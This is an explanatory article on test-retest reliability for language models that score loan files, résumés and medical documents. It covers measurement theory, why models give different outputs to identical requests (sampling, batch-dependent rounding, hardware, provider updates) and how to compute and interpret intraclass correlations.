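# Test-retest reliability as a requirement before deploying language models for consequential judgments

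## Reliability in testing, and the judgments now given to language models

Test-retest reliability is how consistent a measuring procedure's results are when someone repeats it on the same cases. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of people. A candidate who sits one exam on Monday and an equivalent one on Thursday seldom gets the same mark twice. The same concern now applies to large language models, the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because organisations have begun to use them for consequential judgments. These are scores, rankings or recommendations that affect a person's access to work, credit or care.

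Take a lender that has a model rate loan files from 0 to 100 and sends every file with 70 or more on to the next stage. One applicant's file gets 68. A clerk who has mislaid the result submits the identical file an hour later, with identical instructions, and the model returns 73. The applicant's income and debts have not moved. But 70 is the cut score, the score at which the decision changes, so the first run ends the application and the second keeps it alive. (A run is one complete call to the model on one case, with no memory of earlier calls. The case is whatever the model judges, here the file.)

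The five points may be ordinary noise, of a size the lender should have expected, or they may reflect a change in the configuration, which is the model version, prompt, settings and serving route that together produce the judgment. Two numbers are not enough to tell which. They also don't show whether the applicant will repay, which is a separate question that needs its own kind of evidence.

### True scores, error and validity

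Classical test theory, the traditional account of measurement error, begins with one equation:

observed score = true score + error, or X = T + E

The true score T is the average score a case would get over infinitely many runs of one configuration. The error E is the difference between a particular run's score and T, so it averages to zero over many runs. The true score need not be correct. If the loan file would average 71, then 71 is its true score under that configuration, even if the applicant is very likely to default. A different prompt or a newer model version may well give the same file a different true score.

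Reliability is a ratio of variances, defined for a set of cases rather than a single one. Errors are uncorrelated with true scores, so across a set of files the two variances add: Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E). Reliability is the share of the total that comes from real differences between files, Var(T) / Var(X). It runs from 0, where the scores are all noise, to 1, where there is no noise. A retest can estimate it because two runs over the same files share the true scores and have independent errors, so the covariance between the runs is Var(T). Dividing that covariance by Var(X) gives the correlation between the runs, which equals the reliability. For example, if the lender's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, their variance is 100, and if 16 of that is error, reliability is 0.84.

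For a decision about one person, the more useful figure is the standard error of measurement, which is the typical distance between a single score and the true score, in the units of the scale. It equals the standard deviation of the observed scores times √(1 − reliability), which for this lender is 10 × √0.16, or 4 points. The difference between two runs includes the error from both, so its standard deviation is 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points, and a gap of five points is unremarkable. If the standard error had been 1 point, the same gap would have been about three and a half standard deviations, and the lender would have had good reason to check whether the configuration had changed. If the errors follow a bell curve, a score of 68 with a standard error of 4 is compatible with a true score from about 60 to 76, a range with the cut score in the middle.

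The standard error also depends less than the reliability ratio on which files are scored. Suppose the lender starts screening out obviously weak and obviously strong files beforehand, so that the variance of the true scores drops from 84 to 9. With error variance still at 16, reliability falls to 9/25, or 0.36, although the model is as steady as before and the standard error is still 4.

Testers can almost never measure one person's error directly, because people get tired, learn, and remember their earlier answers. Instead, testers usually estimate an average standard error over a population. Using a language model removes most of this difficulty, because the input stays the same between runs and the model keeps no record of earlier ones. A lender can therefore run the model fifty times on one borderline loan file and compute the spread of results for that file. Any variation is error in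 the procedure, since nothing about the applicant has changed.

Validity is how well evidence supports the interpretation and use made of a score. A textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but wrong. Similarly, a lending model might take ten points off every applicant with a gap in employment, on every run. That deduction is part of the true score, so it doesn't show up in the standard error, and averaging more runs won't remove it. *Reliability* also treats reliability as a precondition of validity, on the ground that a procedure with a different result every time cannot be measuring anything. That holds for a reliability of zero, but at 0.84 the scores still separate strong files from weak ones with some error, and the practical question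 is how much error is acceptable for a given decision.

### What the testing profession asks for

The main professional guidance on that issue is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the reference work for people who build tests or use them to make decisions about others. Since 1966, the American Educational Research Association (AERA) has published it jointly with the American Psychological Association (APA) and a society of testing specialists, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME).

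The overarching rule on reliability from AERA, APA and NCME is that each intended use of a score needs its own appropriate evidence. This includes uses of the parts of a score. A model might give résumés consistent overall marks but erratic ones for "leadership", and if recruiters read the leadership mark, it needs a reliability figure too. Higher stakes require more precision, as with a rejection that is hard to undo. AERA, APA and NCME accept less precision when other information will corroborate the result or someone can readily correct a mistake.

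The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, published by AERA, APA and NCME, set no minimum reliability coefficient and leave the acceptable level to professional judgment. Under the Standards, however, it is unacceptable to report only that a test has a reliability of .90. The report must also explain how the testers obtained the number, from which group of people, over what interval, and which conditions stayed fixed or could vary between repetitions. This matters for language models because "consistency" can refer to two different properties. Repeatability is agreement between runs under identical conditions, while reproducibility is agreement between runs when a stated condition changes, such as the wording of the prompt. A vendor who has measured only repeatability should not advertise reproducibility. The Standards likewise warn against treating coefficients that capture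 different kinds of error as interchangeable.

When a score sorts people into classes, such as pass and fail, the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing call for the standard error near the cut score and an estimate of the percentage of people who would fall in the same class on two repetitions. If the passing score is 70, an error of 4 points could change the result for an applicant at 69 but not for one at 95. The Standards also call for separate estimates for relevant subgroups, since a procedure can be more consistent for some groups than for others.

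The test's developer is mainly responsible for all this. The user takes on part of the responsibility when setting the passing standard or relying on local scorers, because local conditions can alter the error. An employer that buys access to a general-purpose model, writes its own prompt and picks its own threshold is in much the same position. The model's developer cannot have measured the reliability of that configuration, because it did not exist until the employer put it together.

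These rules fit language models imperfectly. AERA, APA and NCME define a test as something that elicits a sample of a person's behaviour, but a borrower whose file goes to a model has performed no task. The model is closer to an examiner marking an essay. For subjective marking, the three organisations ask for evidence on the consistency between markers and, separately, on the consistency of the candidate, because markers can agree completely about an essay that the candidate would have written better on another day. Similarly, a model that gives one version of a résumé the same score a hundred times may score the applicant's next draft quite differently.

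*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) sets out what evidence psychologists need before they rely on a language model in their research. When the model is only a tool, say for classifying texts, and its use is repeated or large in scale, the workflow requires test-retest evidence and evidence that equivalent prompts give equivalent results. One-off jobs, such as writing a set of experimental materials, are exempt. Screening job applicants is both repeated and large in scale, and it would be odd to require less evidence for a model that rejects applicants than for one that codes interview transcripts for a journal article.

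The current edition of the testing standards dates from 2014, before language models of this kind existed, so anyone who applies it to one has to argue by analogy. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) named the people who would revise it, and NCME's *President’s Message* (2026) described the revision as on track for public comment in early fall. Zahner reports that NCME members who responded to a survey about the new edition asked for it to address AI, machine learning and automation.

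### Advice and decision in hiring, lending and triage

In hiring, a language model can compare a résumé with a job description and return a score, a short assessment or a ranked list. In lending, models often support the credit decision by extracting figures from bank statements, summarising a file or drafting a memorandum for the underwriter. Having the model rate the file itself, as in the example above, is a more ambitious use. In medicine, a model can take a patient's account of their symptoms and suggest how urgently they need care (triage), or it can draft an order for a doctor to sign.

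In these arrangements the model nominally advises, and a recruiter, underwriter or nurse makes the final decision. The value of that human check depends on what the person looks at. If a recruiter with 400 applications opens only the 30 that the model ranked highest, the ranking alone decides the outcome for the other 370. The lower reliability standard for scores that other evidence will corroborate can therefore apply to the 30 at most. Similarly, in triage, a nurse with the patient in front of her can overrule an urgency rating that looks too low, but a patient at home whose app recommends waiting until Monday may have no one to do so.

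### Inconsistency in the most capable models

The problem has not gone away as models have improved. The best recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated runs and across the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, with individual models between 80.5% and 92.4%.

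Some of the fall is arithmetic. A model that succeeds on 97% of independent attempts will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time, because 0.97 to the fourth power is 0.885. Users still face that lower rate. The same five models solved every family at least once, so they lacked consistency rather than the ability to solve any particular family. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues contrast these failures with AI's great strength elsewhere, citing AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famously hard question about the equations of fluid flow.

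The percentages should not be applied to loan files. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and a random sample of easy questions would presumably produce fewer failures. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, while résumés and credit files consist mostly of text, where extra reasoning time also helped more. Their measure also differs from the psychometric one. They count a model as reliable when it is consistently correct, so a model that gave the same wrong answer on every run would fail their test but score perfectly in a test-retest study. They could use this stricter measure because each question has a gold label, an accepted correct answer. A lender has no such label for a new application and may wait years to learn whether the loan was a good one, but it can check the same day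 whether the model gives the file the same score twice.

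## Why a model gives different answers to the same case

Retesting a language model means sending the same case to the same configuration in a new call. Because nothing carries over from earlier calls, any difference between the judgments comes from the software and hardware, or from changes the provider makes to them between calls.

Repeating an unchanged request measures only repeatability. Reproducibility across prompt wordings and stability across model versions need separate tests. Lin compares reproducibility across wordings to the parallel forms of a test, which are two versions meant to be equivalent. A new wording can change a judgment even without randomness, because the model receives different input. Lin mentions moral judgments that shifted when researchers relabelled "Case 1" as "(A)". A lender could therefore get a score of 68 for a case on every one of a hundred runs with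 one prompt, and 73 for the same case on every one of a hundred runs with another prompt that any underwriter would read as the same request.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a number. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next step. A setting called temperature (T) controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token:

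probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the model is about to write the score for the loan file and has only two possible tokens. At temperature 1, "68" has a probability of 60% and "73" has 40%, so two independent runs will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Changing the temperature to T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to 1. The probability of "68" becomes 69% at a temperature of 0.5, 98% at 0.1, and 55% at 2. Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so by convention the software takes the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. The applicant would then get 68 on every run and stay below the cut score, as long as "68" remains the more likely token.

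Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before the verdict, and every token in it is another random sample. A different word early on changes the input to every later step, so the reasoning may focus on the applicant's debts in one run and on her salary in another.

Some services also accept a seed, a starting number for the random-number generator. The same seed produces the same sequence of draws, but the draws only lead to the same tokens if the probabilities are the same too. If the generator returns 0.6001 and the probability of "68" is 0.6000, the software picks "73". Should that probability come out as 0.6002 on the next run, the same draw gives "68". (Even a seed that worked perfectly would only settle which of the two scores the applicant gets, a point that belongs with validity.)

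### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

Probabilities can differ between identical requests because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two answers for 1000 + 4 + 4. Going from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem with floating-point numbers, the standard format for fractions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals. The exact answer is zero, and all the totals were close to it.

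A model performs a huge number of such additions for each token. The discrepancies are usually too small to matter, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two greedy runs on the same question that diverged at a single word. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

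The order of the additions can change even when the request does not. Yuan and colleagues give a version of a common explanation, which is that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines quotes them and argues that this explanation misses the main cause, because the operations a model uses to produce text don't normally depend on which core finishes first. For example, repeating one matrix multiplication on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time.

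Thinking Machines attributes the differences to changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The fastest way to divide the sums among the cores depends on that number. With many requests, each core can add up a whole row of numbers by itself, but with few, the software splits a row among several cores to keep them busy, so the additions happen in a different order. A loan file could therefore get a different score because of how many other people were using the service at the same moment, even though nothing from their requests enters the lender's.

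The best evidence for this account is that fixing the order of addition removed the variation. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and publicly available weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Thinking Machines then switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

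The fix slows generation. In a separate test on a smaller Qwen model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some optimisation. The optimised version still took about 60% longer than the standard software, though Thinking Machines had put little effort into tuning it.

Rounding can have a larger effect in a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding difference can send the token to a different expert, which performs a different calculation. Some implementations also limit how many tokens an expert can process per batch, so other users' tokens can crowd out the lender's. The large Qwen model is a mixture of experts, and batch-invariant arithmetic alone made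 its answers identical, so routing was not an independent source of variation in that setup.

### Numerical precision and hardware

Yuan and colleagues ran four small open-weight models (7 or 8 billion parameters) with greedy decoding on mathematics and programming problems, under 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They repeated the tests in three number formats. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps 7 bits for the digits of a number, compared with 10 in FP16 and 23 in the 32-bit format FP32.

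On a set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of one model's answers diverged somewhere across the 12 combinations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The model's accuracy on those problems varied little, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The paper's headline figure, a standard deviation of 9 points for the same model, comes from a competition set of only 30 problems, where 9 points is roughly three problems. Even when average accuracy is nearly constant, individual answers can change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and a loan applicant is affected by one answer.

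The two models trained to reason at length were generally less stable than the others, which may be because longer answers have more chances to diverge. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing between runs, a 100-token answer would diverge 1% of the time and a 10,000-token answer 63% of the time.

FP32 doubles both memory use and running time relative to BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, a compromise that stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. A company that rents its model can't choose either option, because the provider sets the number format and the hardware.

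### Which current models accept a temperature or a seed

Many current models no longer let users set the temperature to 0, the traditional advice for getting consistent output. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers should leave temperature out of their requests, and some values produce an error. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* covers an earlier model in the same line, for which temperature must be 1.0 or left unset, so sampling is always on.

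Google deprecated the temperature setting for its Gemini models in July 2026, and its *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists removing the setting in a checklist for developers. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the service still accepts requests that contain a temperature but ignores the value. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour for a Claude model that OpenRouter resells. This is arguably worse than an error message, because a lender's logs could show temperature 0 for thousands of decisions the model made at another temperature.

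*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-6-astra and gpt-6-luna accepted a seed but rejected a temperature setting when tested in October. The Gemini models also accepted a seed, but the Claude models did not. Providers promise only "best effort" for the seed. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own server can still fully control both the temperature and the seed.

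### Repeated judgments on medical-device documents

Suzuki's study is the closest of these to a consequential judgment, because the models had to decide whether a document met a requirement and quote the evidence. The documents were public US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) paperwork for blood glucose meters. Each answer consisted of a label (Satisfied, Not satisfied or Cannot determine), a reason, and the supporting passages and files. Suzuki tested seven commercial models, each through both the developer's own service and a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Azure. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to each of these 14 deployments five times a day on two consecutive days, using byte-identical requests and the most deterministic settings each deployment accepted.

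None of the 14 deployments gave the same output throughout. Ten changed at least one label within a single day, and two more did so between the days. The table gives the number of prompts, out of 70, on which the output changed within the first day's five runs. Where there are two numbers, the first is for the developer's own service and the second is for the cloud platform.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Seed | Label changed | Cited passages changed | Any of the text changed |
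|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.8-flash | ignored | accepted | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 14 / 11 |
| gemini-3.6-flash | ignored | accepted | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 52 / 61 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | accepted | not accepted | 4 / 0 | 11 / 1 | 31 / 2 |
| claude-opus-5-5 | rejected | not accepted | 11 / 10 | 23 / 28 | 70 / 70 |
| claude-haiku-5-5 | rejected | not accepted | 13 / 14 | 42 / 42 | 70 / 70 |
| gpt-6-astra | rejected | accepted | 6 / 10 | 11 / 15 | 70 / 70 |
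| gpt-6-luna | rejected | accepted | 14 / 18 | 20 / 25 | 70 / 70 |
| gemma-4-31b, on Suzuki's own server | accepted | accepted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In five runs of the same prompt on the same day, claude-opus-5-5 assessed whether a manufacturer had tested at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. One run answered Satisfied and cited a study with ten meters. Another answered Not satisfied and cited a different study in the same document, with five meters and two measurements each. The other three answered Cannot determine. An expert checking only one of these assessments would have had no sign that the model could give a different answer.

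The zeros in the table are weak evidence of stability. When five runs of a prompt give the same answer, the chance that any one run gives a different answer could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The Gemini models had low counts even though temperature was not controlled, so sampling at a provider's default temperature doesn't necessarily produce unstable labels.

Setting the models to their lowest reasoning level increased the number of prompts with a changed label in seven of the eight deployments that allowed the adjustment. For gpt-6-luna through OpenAI's own service, the number rose from 14 to 42. This is slightly at odds with the idea that long reasoning makes models unstable. Longer reasoning may make the wording vary more between runs but lead more of the runs to the same verdict.

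The access route clearly mattered for one model. Claude-haiku-4-5 changed its cited passages on 11 prompts through Anthropic's service and on one through Amazon Bedrock, a gap that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). It also changed its label four times through Anthropic's service and never through Bedrock, but that gap could be chance. Suzuki could only observe the commercial services from outside and does not say what caused the difference. Whatever the cause, an employer or lender may find that a reliability figure measured on one route does not hold on another.

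### What made the document pipeline deterministic

The last row of the table shows Suzuki's control, the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B on a single GPU with batch-invariant software. All 700 outputs over two days were identical across repeats of the same prompt. Suzuki then sent the prompts from eight senders at once, which makes the batches vary. The outputs still matched with batch invariance on, but when Suzuki turned it off and changed nothing else, the text varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the label on five. Batch invariance made the run 18% slower, a much smaller slowdown than in Thinking Machines' early version.

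The judging model is only one stage of such a system. Before it runs, other software extracts text from the PDFs, reads scanned pages by optical character recognition (OCR), and retrieves the six passages that best match the requirement. To make these stages repeatable, Suzuki ran the OCR models with batch invariance, processed texts one at a time when computing the numerical representations used for search, and replaced the usual approximate search with an exact one. The complete pipeline then made 776 assessments from 337 documents, and every stage produced the same bytes after interruptions, in a different document order, on a later day, and on a second machine with the same type of GPU. When Suzuki removed batch invariance from the OCR stage and processed 16 documents at once, the extracted text changed for 13 of 42 scanned documents. A hiring system that reads scanned résumés could likewise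 give its language model different text for the same résumé.

The guarantee holds only within one type of GPU. Moving the pipeline from one type of NVIDIA GPU to another changed 34 of the 776 labels, and in 30 of those cases the judging model had received exactly the same prompt. Suzuki works for the company that sells the pipeline, and no outside group has yet reproduced the result. The study also didn't check whether any assessment was right.

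### Updates and retirements

A model can also change while its name stays the same. In Suzuki's test, gemini-3.8-flash labeled every prompt consistently within each day, but its label changed on the second day for one prompt sent through one route and two sent through the other. A lender that ran all its retests in one afternoon would have called those labels stable. The cause could be an update, different hardware or something else that customers can't see.

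Providers announce other changes publicly, but customers have to read the announcements to know about them. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026 and deprecated it eight weeks later. Since 8 October, Google has automatically redirected requests for that model to gemini-3.8-flash, and requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash. Suzuki had sent 200 requests to gemini-3.5-flash on 4 October, so a retest a week later would have measured a different model. On 15 December, Google will also start redirecting requests for gemini-4-argon, which it released only in October, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements. The replacement model can use more tokens to reason about complex tasks.

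Default settings can change between model versions. Anthropic warns that a request that doesn't specify reasoning effort runs at medium effort on Claude Opus 5.5 and at high effort on Claude Fable 5.2. The request succeeds on both, and the customer sees the change only in cost, waiting time and results.

After a provider shuts a model down, nobody outside the company can retest a judgment made with it. Google shut down its Gemini 2.0 models on 1 June 2026, so an applicant who now contests a score from one of them can at best see the stored output. Lin advises researchers to record the provider, model, version, date and settings, and to keep the raw outputs. Suzuki's results are a reason to also record the serving route and, for anyone running their own server, the GPU type and the software's scheduling settings.

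Repeating an unchanged request measures the combined effect of several of these causes. Generalizability theory provides methods for estimating how much each one contributes. The table below matches each cause to the retest most likely to reveal it.

| Cause | Retest that would reveal it | What the retest measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send the same request many times in one session, with the settings used for real decisions | Repeatability |
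| Batch size changing with server load | Repeat the request at quiet and busy hours; on an own server, send it alone and then among others at temperature 0 | Repeatability |
| Expert routing | Same as for batch size; only someone with access to the server can separate the two | Repeatability |
| OCR and retrieval | Start again from the original documents and compare the output of every stage | Repeatability |
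| Number format or GPU type | Run the same cases on the other format or hardware at temperature 0 | Reproducibility across hardware |
| Different host for the same model | Send the same requests through both routes on the same day | Reproducibility across routes |
| Prompt wording | Put the same cases into several equivalent prompts, with repeated runs of each | Reproducibility across wordings |
| Change under an unchanged model name | Rerun a fixed set of cases every week and compare the differences between weeks with those within a day | Stability over time |
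| Announced replacement or retirement | Run the old and new versions on the same cases before the switch | Stability across versions |

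## Intraclass correlation across repeated runs

A lender that runs the model several times on each loan file gets a table of scores with one row per file and one column per run. The scores differ between rows because the files differ, and within a row because the model is inconsistent. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of total variance that comes from differences between files. It is the reliability ratio of classical test theory, estimated from repeated measurements.

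### Between-case and within-case variance

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, split the true score in the equation X = T + E into two parts:

xᵢⱼ = μ + rᵢ + vᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the score of case i on run j, and μ is the average over all cases. The term rᵢ is the distance between the true score of case i and that average, and vᵢⱼ is the error on that run. The reliability ratio then becomes

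ICC = σ²ᵣ / (σ²ᵣ + σ²ᵥ)

where σ²ᵣ is the between-case variance and σ²ᵥ the within-case variance.

Suppose the true scores of a lender's applicants have a standard deviation of 10 points on a 0–100 scale, and repeated runs on one file have a standard deviation of 4. The ICC is then 100 / (100 + 16), or 0.86. (The earlier loan example gave 0.84 because the 10 points there described the observed scores, which already include error.)

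The lender doesn't know these variances and has to estimate them from the table. For the within-case variance, it calculates the variance of the scores in each row and averages the results. Statisticians call this the mean square within cases, MSW. The between-case variance takes another step, because the row averages also contain some noise. With k runs per case, the variance of the row averages estimates σ²ᵣ + σ²ᵥ/k. Multiplying it by k gives the mean square between cases, MSB, which estimates kσ²ᵣ + σ²ᵥ. Subtracting MSW and dividing by k leaves σ²ᵣ, and putting both estimates into the ratio gives

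ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

With three runs per file, the lender should find an MSB of around 316 and an MSW of around 16, so the intraclass correlation is again (316 − 16)/(316 + 2 × 16) = 300/348, or 0.86.

### The same noise in a narrower pool

When a lender screens out the obviously strong and weak files beforehand, reliability drops, an effect psychometricians call range restriction. If screening cuts the standard deviation of the true scores from 10 points to 4 while the standard error stays at 4 points, the ICC falls to 16 / (16 + 16), or 0.50. Because the standard error is unchanged, a file with a true score of 71 is just as likely to land below a cut score of 70 as before.

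A more varied test set raises the ICC. If a vendor tests the same model on a set that includes hopeless and flawless applications, and the true scores have a standard deviation of 20, the ICC rises to 400/416, or 0.96. The vendor may be acting in good faith. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, advise researchers to use at least 30 heterogeneous cases, because a sample with little variety can make a good instrument look poor. But a lender that uses the model only on borderline files needs the ICC for borderline files. Because an ICC depends on both the model and the cases, it means little without a description of the cases.

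The lender could also run every file three times and use the average. Averaging divides the error variance by three, from 16 to 5.3, and the ICC of the average is 0.95 in the full pool and 0.75 in the narrow one. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same results directly from the single-run ICC:

ICC of the mean of k runs = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

| Pool | SD of true scores | Standard error, one run | ICC, one run | Standard error, mean of three | ICC, mean of three |
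|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 10 | 4 | 0.86 | 2.3 | 0.95 |
| Pre-screened applicants | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 2.3 | 0.75 |

To reach an ICC of 0.90, the lender would need two runs per file in the full pool and nine in the pre-screened one. The formula can also give the single-run ICC when a study reports only the ICC of an average of k runs. The single-run ICC is the reported ICC divided by (k − (k − 1) × reported ICC).

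### Which form fits a system that calls the model once

Shrout and Fleiss (1979) distinguished six forms of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), and McGraw and Wong (1996) expanded the list to ten. Different forms can give different results on the same data, so "ICC = 0.9" is ambiguous unless the form is specified.

For a deployed system, the most important choice is between the ICC of a single run and that of a mean. In Shrout and Fleiss's notation, ICC(3,1) is for a single measurement and ICC(3,k) is for the mean of k measurements; the 3 identifies the statistical model. If the lender calls the model once and acts on the answer, only the single-run ICC describes the reliability of the judgments applicants get. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash assess callers' emotions,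 engagement and similar states in 552 segments of call-centre recordings, four times each. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, none of the 23 measures of cognitive style reached an ICC of 0.75 on a single run, but 20 did when averaged over four runs. Overall, only 31 of the study's 213 measures met its reliability criteria.

Another choice is between consistency and absolute agreement. Suppose the lender scores all its files on Monday and again on Thursday, and a change at the provider in between raises every score by 5 points. The consistency ICC ignores shifts that affect every case equally, so it stays at 0.86. The agreement ICC counts the shift as error. This adds 12.5 (half the square of the difference) to the variance, so the ICC falls to 100/128.5, or 0.78. With a fixed cut score, the lender needs the agreement version, because a 5-point rise passes applicants who would have failed on Monday. Consistency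 would be enough if the lender only ranked files scored in the same session. Koo and Li recommend absolute agreement for all test-retest studies.

The table expresses each form of the intraclass correlation as a ratio of variances, following ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark's *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*. C is the variance between cases, W is all the variance within a case, S is the variance between sessions, and E is the remaining variance. For the mean of k runs, every term except C is divided by k.

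| Form | ICC of one run | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | C / (C + W) | Independent calls with no common sessions |
| Two-way, consistency | C / (C + E) | Every session covers all cases, and only the ranking matters |
| Two-way, absolute agreement | C / (C + S + E) | Every session covers all cases, and the level of the score matters |

A two-way ICC makes sense only if the scores in each column have something in common, such as the examiner who marked them. With independent calls to a model, the second run on one file has no connection to the second run on another, so the lender could shuffle the scores within each row without losing information. The single-run, one-way ICC is then the natural choice. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* similarly recommends the one-way form for a single rater without systematic bias.

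If the runs took place in sessions, Liljequist and colleagues suggest calculating all three ICCs. Nearly equal values indicate no systematic shift between sessions. A consistency ICC clearly above the agreement ICC is evidence of a shift, so the lender can easily check for unannounced changes to a model by comparing the two.

Researchers also disagree about whether to treat repeated measurements as "fixed", meaning the only ones of interest, or as a random sample of many possible ones. Koo and Li treat retests as fixed, while ten Hove and colleagues argue that raters should seldom if ever count as fixed. Treating runs as a random sample seems right for language models, since future applicants will be judged in runs outside the study. Krzemińska and colleagues chose the fixed form, ICC(3,1), but the formula they print under that name is the one-way formula given above. The mismatch does little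 harm because the two formulas give almost the same value when runs are independent, but it shows that readers evidently can't tell from the label alone which ICC a study used.

### Where the thresholds come from

Koo and Li call an ICC below 0.5 poor, from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, from 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. They took these bands from a textbook and state that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability. According to *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine*, most authors use a different scale, by Cicchetti and Sparrow, on which "excellent" starts at 0.75. An ICC of 0.80 is therefore good on Koo and Li's scale but excellent on Cicchetti and Sparrow's.

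Koo and Li also apply the labels to the 95% confidence interval, not just the estimate. In their example with three raters and 30 subjects, the ICC is 0.932 and the interval runs from 0.879 to 0.965, so they would describe the reliability as good to excellent.

Textbooks often recommend a reliability of 0.90 or higher for decisions about individuals. Sijtsma and van der Ark (2015), in *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited and Practical Recommendations*, call such advice misguided because reliability describes a group and does not directly measure the precision of one person's score. They recommend using the standard error instead. The lender's numbers support this recommendation. With an ICC of 0.90, the standard error is 3.3 points if the true scores have a standard deviation of 10, and 6.7 points if it is 20. An applicant near the cut score is much worse off in the second case, although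 both models pass the threshold.

Conventions of this kind tend to become fixed as researchers copy them from one another. Lance, Butts and Michels, in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, traced four widely cited cutoffs to their supposed origins and found that those sources only partly supported them. A threshold of 0.90 may still be a useful warning sign, but a lender can better justify a limit in points, based on how much error its decision can tolerate.

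### High correlations and frequent disagreement

A model can have a high ICC and still rarely give the same score twice. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had three models mark 996 students' answers to science questions, three times each. The models rated five aspects of each answer from 0 to 4, and the score was the average of the five ratings. Zhao and Li name the models (GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen) but not their versions, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

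GPT had a single-run ICC of 0.935, but its runs gave exactly the same score only 36% of the time. Qianwen was similar, with 0.945 and 41%, and DeepSeek did better, with 0.977 and 72%. Exact agreement is a demanding measure here because a one-mark change on a single aspect shifts the average by 0.2. Still, GPT's scores differed between runs by 0.242 on average, or 6 points on a 0–100 scale. If the errors follow a bell curve, that implies a standard error of about 5 points. GPT was therefore noisier than the lender's hypothetical model, which has a standard error of 4 points, but it had a higher ICC because the students' answers ranged from correct to completely off the subject, which made the between-case variance much larger.

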